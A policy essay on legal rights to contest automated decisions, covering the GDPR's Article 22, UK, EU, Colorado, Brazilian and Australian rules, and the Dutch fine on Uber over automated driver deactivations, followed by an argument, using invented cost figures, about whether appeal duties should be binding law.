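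The directive covers only federal bodies, so it does not help a Canadian who is refused a bank loan. In Quebec she would have a separate statutory right, because a business there that makes a decision about someone by exclusively automated means must let that person present observations to an employee who is in a position to review the decision.

### Statutes and statutory codes

The answers to the four questions are very different under Article 22. The deciding organisation owes the duty to the person affected, who can complain to a regulator or go to court. A regulator can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching people's rights under the GDPR, and a person who suffers damage from the breach can claim compensation. Only legislators can withdraw the duty, however expensive it becomes for the organisation.

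Enforcement can still be slow, as the six years between the first complaint and the Uber fine show.

A statutory code has a legal status between that of a statute and ordinary guidance. Parliament or a minister requires a regulator to write it, but the code explains duties set out in other law. The planned British code on AI and automated decisions would be one. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, failing to follow such a code does not by itself make an organisation liable, but a court must take any relevant part into account.

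The code could matter a good deal to the courier whose account the app closed because of a wrong map. If it repeats the draft guidance on training reviewers and showing them the original data, he could ask a judge to consider those points when deciding whether he received a real human review. He would still have to show that the company broke the law, not just the code. The regulator could later amend the code, though it would have to put any changes before Parliament.

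### A treaty between states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign, but signing does not bind them to carry it out. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, to come into force, and it then binds only those that have ratified it.

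The convention requires states to make effective remedies available when AI systems violate human rights. When a system could significantly affect those rights, people should get enough information to contest decisions it made or substantially informed, including decisions that weren't solely automated. The convention's text doesn't expressly require a human reviewer, but its explanatory report mentions human review before or after a decision as an example of a safeguard.

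The convention covers public authorities and private companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, a state can either apply the same obligations or address the risks by other measures. The loan applicant might therefore gain much more in one country than in another. She also couldn't take her lender to an international court under the convention, because it relies on reports and meetings between its parties. A state can leave by giving notice.

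The convention is useful to her for what it leads her own legislature to do. A government that has ratified it would find it harder to abolish every means of challenging an AI decision, and she could cite the convention to argue for a generous reading of national law.

### The four answers side by side

| Instrument | Who owes the duty | Who can enforce it | What follows a breach | Who can withdraw it |
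|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lender's own appeals policy | The lender, by choice | Usually nobody, unless a contract or consumer law applies | Complaints, lost customers, perhaps action for deception | The lender |
| UK white paper principles, 2023 | Nobody in law | Nobody | Political criticism | The government |
| US Blueprint, 2022 | Nobody in law | Nobody | Political criticism | The White House |
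| Canada's directive | Federal departments | The Treasury Board, with courts in a limited role | Mostly internal measures | The Treasury Board |
| Planned UK statutory code | Organisations already under data protection law | The regulator and courts, through the underlying law | The code counts in deciding whether someone broke the law | The regulator, with Parliament's involvement |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The deciding organisation | The person affected, regulators and courts | Orders, fines and compensation | The EU's legislators |
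| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Mainly the other states | Diplomatic pressure | Each state, for itself |

The table is only roughly in order of increasing force. A claimant dealing with a Canadian department may get more from the directive than from a treaty, although the treaty is the more formal document. A good company policy may resolve her case faster than a statute that the local regulator never enforces. The table shows what she can fall back on if the organisation stops cooperating.

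### Britain after 5 February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. This changed what counts as a breach, but the duty is as binding as before.

Under the old law, a lender needed one of the permitted grounds to let software refuse the loan applicant. Without one, it broke the law even if it offered an excellent appeal. Now the breach is usually a failure to provide the safeguards.

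Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026) that the change does not apply to earlier decisions. If the software refused her on 4 February, the old Article 22 governs the refusal, but the new articles apply if it did so a day later. Complaints about older decisions may therefore keep the old rules relevant for some time.

No company can withdraw the new right, but a minister could narrow it without a new Act by using the power in Article 22D.

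### The EU's attempt to loosen Article 22

The EU may also make automated decisions easier to justify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws that would rewrite the opening of Article 22. The article now gives people a right, with three exceptions. The Commission's version would instead allow organisations to make significant decisions by automation alone, but only in those three cases.

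The CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition, and it would remain one after that change of form, because "only where" would still prohibit everything outside the exceptions. But people would lose the explicit statement that they have a right, which could affect the outcome of a close case.

The more important change was to the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. EU data protection authorities have interpreted "necessary" to mean that no other effective and less intrusive method exists. A lender with 50,000 applications a day can plausibly argue that its staff couldn't read them all, but one with 30 a week would struggle to make that argument, because two employees could read them. The Commission wanted to allow the exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", which would let the small lender automate its decisions too.

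The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, first rejected the idea and then restored most of it. Its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February, deleted the Commission's wording. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft*. It warned that the Commission's version could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contracts, and advised governments not to reopen the point.

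They did reopen it, and by 21 May the amendment was back in a different form in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). This draft restored the statement that people have a right not to be subject to these decisions, but kept the Commission's looser test for contracts. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position of 22 June, did the same.

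A recital in the June draft explains the looser test. An organisation would not be barred from leaving a decision to software just because a human could make it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the organisation should choose the least intrusive one. It would therefore compare software only with other software, and would not have to consider using a loan officer instead.

The right to appeal would remain, because both drafts kept the safeguards now in Article 22(3). The looser test might even give more people that right. Suppose the small lender now has an employee read each application, so its decisions aren't solely automated. If it switched to software, applicants would lose the employee's reading but gain the right to a human review. That exchange would suit the applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment, but not someone who never thinks of appealing and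 whose unusual circumstances a careful employee would have noticed.

It is less certain whether the June wording survived into the Council's final position. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed a revised text on 21 October. White's summary of the final position covers personal data, AI training, cookies and security incidents, but does not mention Article 22. The June draft shows only what governments were prepared to consider four months earlier.

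In late October the European Parliament had not adopted its own position, and Rijo reports more than 1,000 proposed amendments there. In March EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, which now looks very optimistic. Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

### A less visible change to access requests

The Digital Omnibus could also affect appeals by limiting people's right to see their own data. The loan applicant may need that right to discover the missed payment, and CK used it in her case against Dun & Bradstreet. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if a person abused the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data".

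A lender could have used those words against almost anyone preparing an appeal, by arguing that the applicant wanted her file to get a loan, not to protect her data. The better answer is that checking a record for errors is a central purpose of data protection, whatever she hopes to do afterwards. But she might have had to argue this with a lender that had already refused her.

The June draft is safer for the applicant. It refers to an "abusive intention" that the organisation must be able to demonstrate, and requires the organisation to give reasons if it refuses a request. EDRi wanted lawmakers to add that a request isn't abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory. That would help an applicant who received a generic rejection letter, because she can't ask for the record that counted against her until she knows which one it was.

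The proposal also exempts some organisations from telling people how they use personal data, mainly those with a simple and direct relationship with the people concerned, such as a craftsman with a client. The exemption would not apply to organisations that make automated decisions under Article 22, so a lender that makes such decisions would still have to disclose that it does.

### When the AI Act's right to an explanation starts

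The AI Act's main rules on uses such as credit and recruitment were postponed and now start on 2 December 2027. The Council gave the AI amendments final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the postponement to delays to standards, guidance and national authorities.

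That leaves it unclear whether Article 86, the right to an explanation, already applies. A rejected candidate could argue that it does, because the article is in a different chapter from the main obligations for high-risk systems and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. An employer could reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules defining them have not started to apply. The employer's reading seems more likely to succeed, so candidates cannot count on an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027. The GDPR's right to an explanation does not depend on this date.

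### Colorado's law and its unfinished rules

Legislators can take back a right before anyone has used it, as Colorado's did. From February 2026, a state law passed in 2024 would have let consumers appeal certain adverse decisions made with AI, with human review if technically feasible. It left enforcement to the attorney general, so a refused applicant could have complained but not sued under it. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law until June 2026. A right to request human review is now expected to begin in January 2027 under a newer law, the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act.

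Much of what the newer law requires in practice will depend on rules from the Colorado Department of Law, which published an interim draft on 6 October 2026. Kerry Thornhill's comment on that draft, summarised by Contestability, gives an example of how much the wording matters. An employer could tell a rejected applicant that it considered "employment information", or it could tell him that its records showed four months of relevant experience and that the job required twelve.

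Only the second statement gives him something to dispute, such as a job missing from the record, uncounted part-time work or the twelve-month requirement itself. Thornhill wants the rules to require reasons this specific, including how the software's output contributed to the refusal.

She also wants employers to separate the factors that produced a score from their reasons for acting on it, much as Diakopoulos separates explanation from justification. If an employer rejects everyone who scores below 60, an applicant who scored 58 could then question the cutoff as well as the score.

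A related distinction in the comment is between correcting personal data and disputing an inference. An applicant can prove that he worked somewhere for a year. But if the software infers from his frequent job changes that he is unreliable, that conclusion may be unfair even if every date is accurate. A rule that only let him correct data would not let him challenge the conclusion.

These are only proposals, but they show how much a legislature leaves open when it grants "human review" and lets an agency fill in the details. The department could write rules that make the right useful, or rules that an employer can satisfy with a form letter. It could also change those rules more easily than legislators could change the Act.

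### Brazil: a review, but not necessarily by a person

Brazil's general data protection law gives people the right to request a review of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect their interests. These expressly include decisions that define a person's credit, consumer or professional profile. The right is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because the decision's effect need not be legal or similarly significant.

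But the law does not require a person to carry out the review. The version passed in August 2018 required review "by a natural person", but a presidential measure removed those words that December, before the law took effect. Congress then tried to restore the requirement, but President Bolsonaro vetoed it in July 2019. His government argued that human review would threaten the business models of many companies, particularly start-ups, and affect how lenders analyse credit risk. Congress didn't override the veto.

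So a Brazilian lender can answer an appeal by running the application through software again. This could take seconds, and it might be enough if the loan applicant had first persuaded the credit agency to delete the false record of a missed payment. If the record were still there, the software would probably refuse her again. She could send her bank statement, but the law doesn't ensure that anyone reads it.

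If she asks, the lender must also give her clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to trade secrets. If it refuses on grounds of trade secrecy, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. That audit could uncover a problem affecting thousands of borrowers, but it is poorly suited to finding a false payment record in one borrower's file.

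Brazil's wording lets lenders decide whether to use a second AI as the reviewer. A careful bank could use one to approve clear corrections and pass the rest to staff, but a careless bank that reused the model behind the original decision could also say it had provided a review.

### Australia: disclosure without a review

Australia has adopted a different part of the European rules. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or does something substantially and directly related to making one.

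This covers more decisions than Article 22. If a recruiter relies on software that ranks candidates, her employer may have to disclose it even if she reads each CV carefully before deciding. An organisation gains little by adding a token human check, because the duty doesn't depend on whether the decision is solely automated.

However, the employer's privacy policy has to disclose only the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or help to make. The employer doesn't have to tell the rejected accountant that software scored him, or that the professional register listed his certificate as expired, so he may read an accurate policy and still not know why he was rejected. The new duty also doesn't entitle him to a human review.

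He does have other rights, including the right to request access to his personal information and have errors corrected. People can often challenge Australian government decisions in a tribunal that reconsiders the merits, so the lack of review matters most in the private sector. An accountant rejected by a private employer could get the register corrected and send the employer proof, but the new disclosure rules would not require anyone there to reconsider him.

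## Whether the duty to offer an appeal should be law

When a private employer in Australia rejects the accountant, he gets a second look only if the employer chooses to give him one. A law could require it, but the fact that appeals help people isn't enough to justify such a law, because companies might offer them anyway. The argument for a binding duty has four premises:

1. People affected by automated decisions often cannot go elsewhere.
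2. Organisations gain too little from correcting errors to offer good appeals unprompted.
3. An organisation can withdraw a voluntary promise or hollow it out.
4. An enforceable duty changes what organisations do, at an acceptable cost.

The last premise matters most. A duty that changed nothing would leave people no better off, however badly companies behaved without it.

### Who can go elsewhere

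In its draft impact assessment, the ICO notes that people who use some public services cannot easily switch providers, so they may have little choice but to accept an automated decision. A benefit claimant, for example, has only one government to claim from. The ICO adds that when such decisions go wrong, the people affected often suffer delays, stress and unfair outcomes, while the organisation that runs the system does not.

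Borrowers have more choice. If one lender's model misjudges a good applicant, a competitor may approve her the next day, which is quicker than most appeals. But the loan applicant's problem is in her credit file, so every lender that uses the same agency will see the same missed payment. The accountant will have the same trouble with any employer that checks the register.

The premise is therefore sound for decisions by the state and for errors in shared records. It is weaker when only one company in a competitive market makes the error. But an applicant who gets no reasons can't tell which kind of error she faces, and may be refused several times before she finds out.

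### What a correction is worth to the lender

An invented example shows why a lender might not offer a good appeal. Suppose a review costs the lender £40, 30% of appeals involve a real error, and reviewers fix 60% of those errors. Then 18 in every 100 reviews correct an error. Suppose also that each correction earns the lender £25 in profit on a small loan and saves the applicant £600, because they would otherwise have to borrow at a much higher rate.

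| Invented figures, per review | Lender | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a correction | £25 | £600 |
| Expected gain, at an 18% chance of a correction | £4.50 | £108 |
| Cost of the review | £40 | £0 |
| Net result | £35.50 loss | £108 gain |

The lender and the applicant together gain £72.50 from an average review, but a lender that cares only about profit won't offer one. Better reviewers wouldn't change this, because the lender would spend £40 to earn £25 even if every appeal concerned a real error and the reviewers caught them all.

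The table leaves out the cost of reviewers reversing sound refusals. If they reverse 5% of sound refusals, and each bad loan costs the lender £400, the average review costs the lender another £14. The joint gain falls to £58.50, and the lender has even less reason to offer an appeal.

Some appeals aren't worth requiring. Leaving bad loans aside, a correction has to be worth about £222 to the lender and the applicant together before a £40 review pays for itself. Correcting a wrongly refused £20 discount is worth far less, which is a good reason to limit the duty to significant decisions.

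Some applicants would pay the £40 themselves for an expected gain of £108, but a person who has just been refused a loan may not have £40 to spare. A lender that recovered its costs through fees would also have less reason to stop making mistakes, although it could refund the fee to people who win.

### When companies offer appeals unprompted

A lender would offer the appeal without a law if corrections were worth enough to it. If the loan is a mortgage and a correction is worth £1,500 to the lender, the expected gain is £270, well above the £40 cost of the review. Employers short of accountants and delivery apps short of couriers in December have a similar reason to reconsider people they have rejected.

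Appeals are also worth offering when they reveal a fault that affects many people. A review that finds a wrong location on the delivery app's map could save dozens of good couriers from losing their accounts. Bad publicity can also push companies to offer appeals. No law required Meta to create its Oversight Board, but the company was facing heavy criticism over how it moderated posts.

Companies may also offer reviews that are cheap enough to leave them better off. The small-loan lender gains if a review costs less than £4.50, which pays for less than eight minutes of a manager's time at the ICO's figure of £35 an hour. That might be long enough to compare a bank statement with a credit file, but it is unlikely to be long enough to decide whether a hospital stay excuses a missed payment.

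So the premise is too broad. Companies have good reason to offer appeals to valuable customers and in cases they can settle cheaply, but people with small accounts and complicated cases are the most likely to go without one.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) concludes that "human rights protection cannot be left to voluntary measures". It accepts that voluntary codes may reduce discrimination and give legislators ideas, but points out that they usually lack enforcement and that many are too vague to guide anyone. It also cites Wagner's warning about "ethics washing", in which companies treat ethics as an easier option than regulation.

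If a lender withdraws its promise of human review, applicants can see that it is gone from the website. They are less likely to notice if the lender leaves the promise up but cuts the time for each review from ten minutes to one, because they get the same letter either way. Since customers can't see the quality of a review, a lender that pays for good ones wins little extra business.

A law doesn't automatically solve this, because companies can also leave a statutory right with little practical effect, and politicians can remove it, as Brazil's did with human review. The main advantage of a binding duty is that a regulator or court can demand a company's records and compare them with its promises.

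### The Uber fine

The Uber case is the largest test so far of what a binding duty can do. The Dutch data protection authority found that from 2018 to 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts with no human involvement. The software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise fares. The authority also found that it suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low.

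The CNIL dates the group complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers to 2020, with additions in 2021. *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (PersonalData.IO, 2026) dates it to 2019 and names Brahim Ben Ali as the drivers' leader. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, says they got no warning and no chance to appeal.

The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Dutch investigation began in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The complaint led to a €10 million fine in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and a €290 million fine in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

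In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824.99 million over the automated deactivations and for not telling drivers enough about them. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that this was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 4%.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). In a statement published by ABC News, it also complained that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (*Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

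News reports differ on whether Uber admits to ever having automated permanent deactivations. Sterling reports that Uber denies it. According to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026), the company said it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. The courts may have to settle this and haven't yet given a final ruling.

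### What the Uber case proves

The case gives some support to the worry about hollow promises. Uber's description of its current policies may be accurate, but a driver couldn't have used such a description to find out who, if anyone, looked at his account in 2020. It took an authority with legal powers to investigate to produce an official finding.

However, Article 22 had applied to Uber since May 2018, so the case doesn't compare a voluntary promise with a binding duty. The authority found that the company broke the article for about four years, and a critic could fairly call this evidence that binding duties don't work.

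The evidence that the duty changed Uber's conduct is also mixed. The EDPB reports that the violations have stopped, but the fine can't have stopped them, because the conduct at issue ended in 2022 and the fine came in 2026. The cause may have been the investigation, which was under way by then, the drivers' lawsuits in Amsterdam, or a business decision unrelated to the law. Uber says in its defence that it dropped the policies years ago, which is consistent with all three explanations.

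The authority penalised Uber for making the original decisions without human involvement and for providing poor information, so the case was not mainly about appeals. Neither the EDPB nor the CNIL mentions a separate finding that Uber refused drivers a review. Under the British rules in force since February 2026, automatic suspensions like these could often be lawful if Uber gave drivers the required safeguards.

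The six-year wait for the fine further weakens the case for duties, and drivers still have to seek compensation separately. Sterling reports that PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action for them. The fine may also shrink, because Uber is still contesting the penalties from 2023 and 2024 as well. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

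Still, the drivers got further than they could have with a voluntary policy. If Uber's own policy had been their only protection, data protection authorities would have had no rule on automated decisions to enforce, and Uber could probably have ignored the complaint and faced only some bad publicity. The case therefore supports a binding duty in countries that lack one. In the EU, which already had the law, it supports faster enforcement more than new rules.

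### The cost of hearing appeals

The ICO's impact assessment contains one of the few official cost estimates. It calculates that a manager would need three hours and ten minutes to read the draft guidance once, which would cost the organisation £111. It calls this a lower bound, since several teams at a large company would need to read the guidance. If each of the roughly 44,000 British businesses that use automated decisions read it once, the total would be about £4.9 million.

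But hearing appeals costs much more than reading about them. The ICO attributes continuing costs, such as keeping records and handling people's requests, mainly to the legislation and gives no total for them, so its £111 figure doesn't show that the duty itself is cheap. A small lender with 30 appeals a year has to train a reviewer and keep her available, which could cost far more than £40 per case. Large competitors can spread these costs over more cases, so the duty may even help them dominate the market.

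This is a serious objection to requiring a demanding procedure of every company, but a small lender can avoid most of the cost by having a person make the decisions. A lender with only 30 appeals a year probably doesn't have many applications to read. The burden also probably falls mostly on big organisations, since 10% of large businesses use automated decisions, compared with 1% of businesses overall, according to the ICO.

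For a large lender, the cost looks manageable. On the invented figures, 10,000 appeals a year would leave it £355,000 worse off, or £1.78 per loan if it makes 200,000 loans. Applicants would gain £1.08 million. More appeals would raise both the lender's cost and the number of corrections.

Public bodies can weigh the cost of reviews against what algorithms save them. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimates that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. At £40 each, 1% of that would pay for 400,000 reviews. Real benefit reviews may well cost several times as much, but even at £160 each, the same money would pay for 100,000.

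Delay is a weaker objection to appeals than to human involvement in every decision. Software can still approve a good applicant within seconds, and only people who challenge a refusal have to wait for a reviewer. Regulation of this type can also reduce some costs. The British government expected the 2025 Act, which replaced the general prohibition with a right of challenge, to save businesses about £4.7 million a year in legal advice on using AI.

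### Paying someone to click "approve"

A badly written duty can make people worse off. Ljungholm (2026) argues that a decision no longer meets the EU's "solely automated" threshold once a company hires someone to take part in it. The company then pays for a person who adds nothing, and the applicant loses her right to appeal.

How organisations describe their systems gives some sign of this. The ICO notes that many call them "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" rather than automated decision-making. It cites figures for British financial firms showing that 55% of AI uses involve automated decisions, but only 2% of these are fully autonomous. Many of the others probably do involve a person who thinks about the case. The figures don't show how many involve someone who just clicks without considering it, as the ICO's research on recruitment suggests some managers do.

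The objection holds against laws that grant an appeal only when no person took part in the decision, but a binding duty doesn't need that threshold. The Platform Work Directive, for example, grants many couriers an appeal whether or not a person took part, so a company can't avoid the duty by adding a token employee.

Token reviews after the decision are harder to prevent. A company can hire reviewers who uphold almost every decision. Voluntary appeals have the same weakness, though, and a customer who suspects a sham usually can't make the company disclose its records.

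### The right that few people used

The EU's 1995 directive suggests that passing a law is not enough. Article 15 required member states to limit decisions made solely by automated means, but it had little effect. Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2020 that courts and regulators had hardly applied it, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, found that they had scarcely enforced it.

Cases became more common after the GDPR began to apply in 2018. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* draws on more than 70 court judgments, regulators' decisions and guidance documents. That is still a small number for four years across the EU, especially as it includes guidance. PPC Land lists more recent cases, including one from August 2026 in which a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers'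 homes.

The basic rule barely changed between the directive and the GDPR, so its wording probably doesn't explain the increase. The GDPR did give regulators stronger powers that many had lacked, including much larger fines. But software was also making more decisions by then, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, and this would have led to more disputes under the old law too. It is hard to say how much of the increase is due to enforcement.

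PPC Land reports that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention, according to research the Dutch authority published in April 2026. This is a reason to require companies to mention the appeal in every refusal. A voluntary system would not inform more people unless companies chose to advertise the appeal. The finding also means that supporters of the duty shouldn't count a right as a success just because it exists.

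### Sector rules and flexible guidance

A single duty for lenders, delivery apps and benefit offices may not suit any of them well. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks general rules for algorithmic decisions would not be useful, because the uses are too varied. A false accusation of a crime threatens the presumption of innocence, for example, while a badly targeted advertisement usually does little harm. He suggests that legislators take one sector at a time and ask which rules already apply and why, what risks the algorithms create, and whether the law needs to change.

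His argument is persuasive about details. Two weeks may be a reasonable deadline for reviewing a courier's closed account but far too long for someone whose bank has frozen the money she needs for rent. Sector rules can be binding too, though, so his argument doesn't justify leaving appeals to companies. Relying on sector rules alone also leaves gaps, since legislators might cover credit and platform work quickly but not reach job applications like the accountant's for ten years. A short general duty would protect applicants like him in the meantime, and sector rules could add deadlines and remedies.

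Others would prefer guidance, which a regulator can revise as technology changes. The Dutch authority opened a consultation on meaningful human intervention in March 2025, long after the conduct in the Uber case, and a statute could hardly have anticipated everything the consultation covers. Guidance is a sensible way to advise companies on training reviewers or designing their screens.

Guidance is a poor place for the right itself. Barczentewicz (2026), who thinks regulators already read the GDPR too broadly, objects in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council's May draft would have the EDPB specify criteria for decisions under Article 22. Courts generally won't review such guidance. The EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to an EDPB opinion because the opinion had no binding legal effects, and an appeal is pending.

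Barczentewicz's complaint gives companies a reason to prefer a clear statute, although he wants to restrain regulators rather than strengthen the right to appeal. A voluntary principle that a regulator gradually turns into an expectation gives lenders and applicants little certainty. If the law specifies who can appeal, what power the reviewer has and when she must answer, a lender can plan for it and a court can interpret it.

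### Testing the system instead

On the invented figures, the lender pays about £222 for every error that a review corrects. Suppose instead that it spends £100,000 on an audit that finds a faulty data source and prevents 2,000 wrong refusals, at a cost of £50 each. The audit also protects people who would never have appealed. If a regulator can push for only one, the audit looks like the better choice.

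For faults that affect many people, checking systems in advance is probably a better remedy than appeals. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that the law could require public bodies to use only systems that allow audits and have had a proper risk assessment, and that similar rules could cover private decisions about credit, insurance and jobs. A company that finds a fault before launch also prevents the refusals it would have caused, whereas an appeal comes only after a refusal.

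But an audit of the model can miss a single misreported payment, and it can't show that an applicant was in hospital when she missed a payment, which the lender needs to hear from her.

The incentive problem applies to audits as well. A lender that earns only £25 from each correction has little reason to spend £100,000 looking for errors, unless fixing them also prevents losses on bad loans. So the comparison may favour a legal duty to test, but it doesn't favour voluntary action. The GDPR already requires an impact assessment before an organisation introduces many such systems. Legislators can require both testing and individual reviews, and limit the reviews, which are more expensive, to serious losses.

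### What enforcement the duty needs

The penalty for ignoring the duty must be large and likely enough to outweigh what a company saves by ignoring it. The lender with 10,000 appeals saves £355,000 a year if it reviews none of them. If it has a 1% chance of being fined each year, the fine must exceed £35.5 million to make compliance cheaper. Some lenders will comply anyway out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but a law shouldn't depend on that.

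Actual fines can be much rarer than that. PPC Land cites EDPB statistics showing that the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. Many cases involve minor matters or no breach, so this figure isn't a particular lawbreaker's chance of being fined, but it does suggest that a medium-sized lender could reasonably expect to escape a fine. An occasional fine of €825 million may frighten other global platforms but have little effect on that lender.

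A small automatic payment might work better for ordinary cases. If the lender owed an applicant £50 whenever it failed to send a reasoned answer within a month, ignoring her would cost more than the £35.50 it loses on a review. No regulator would have to discover the breach, as long as the lender told her about the payment in the refusal letter. For a courier, the law could require the company to reopen the account if it missed the deadline, unless it could show a strong reason to keep the account closed.

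The payment would ensure that people get an answer, but the answer might not be careful, because a lender could generate one for a few pence. Regulators therefore need to read some of the files. Each year, they could pick 50 closed appeals at random from a large lender, look at the original evidence and check whether the reviewer addressed it. If a lender couldn't produce a record of the review, the law could presume that none took place. That would put the burden of proof on the organisation that has the evidence, as California's SB 947 does for some decisions about workers.

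Groups should be able to bring cases too, as the Uber drivers did. But a driver who wants his account back also needs someone who can order the company to reopen it within weeks. A dispute body or tribunal could do that while the regulator investigates the wider practice.

All of this requires staff. In 2020, Zuiderveen Borgesius described data protection authorities as overburdened and wanted them to have enough money to hire technical experts. According to PPC Land, the EDPB warned in July 2026 that rising numbers of complaints, partly driven by AI, were stretching regulators. A legislature that creates the duty should therefore fund the people who check the files, perhaps through a levy on large organisations that automate decisions.
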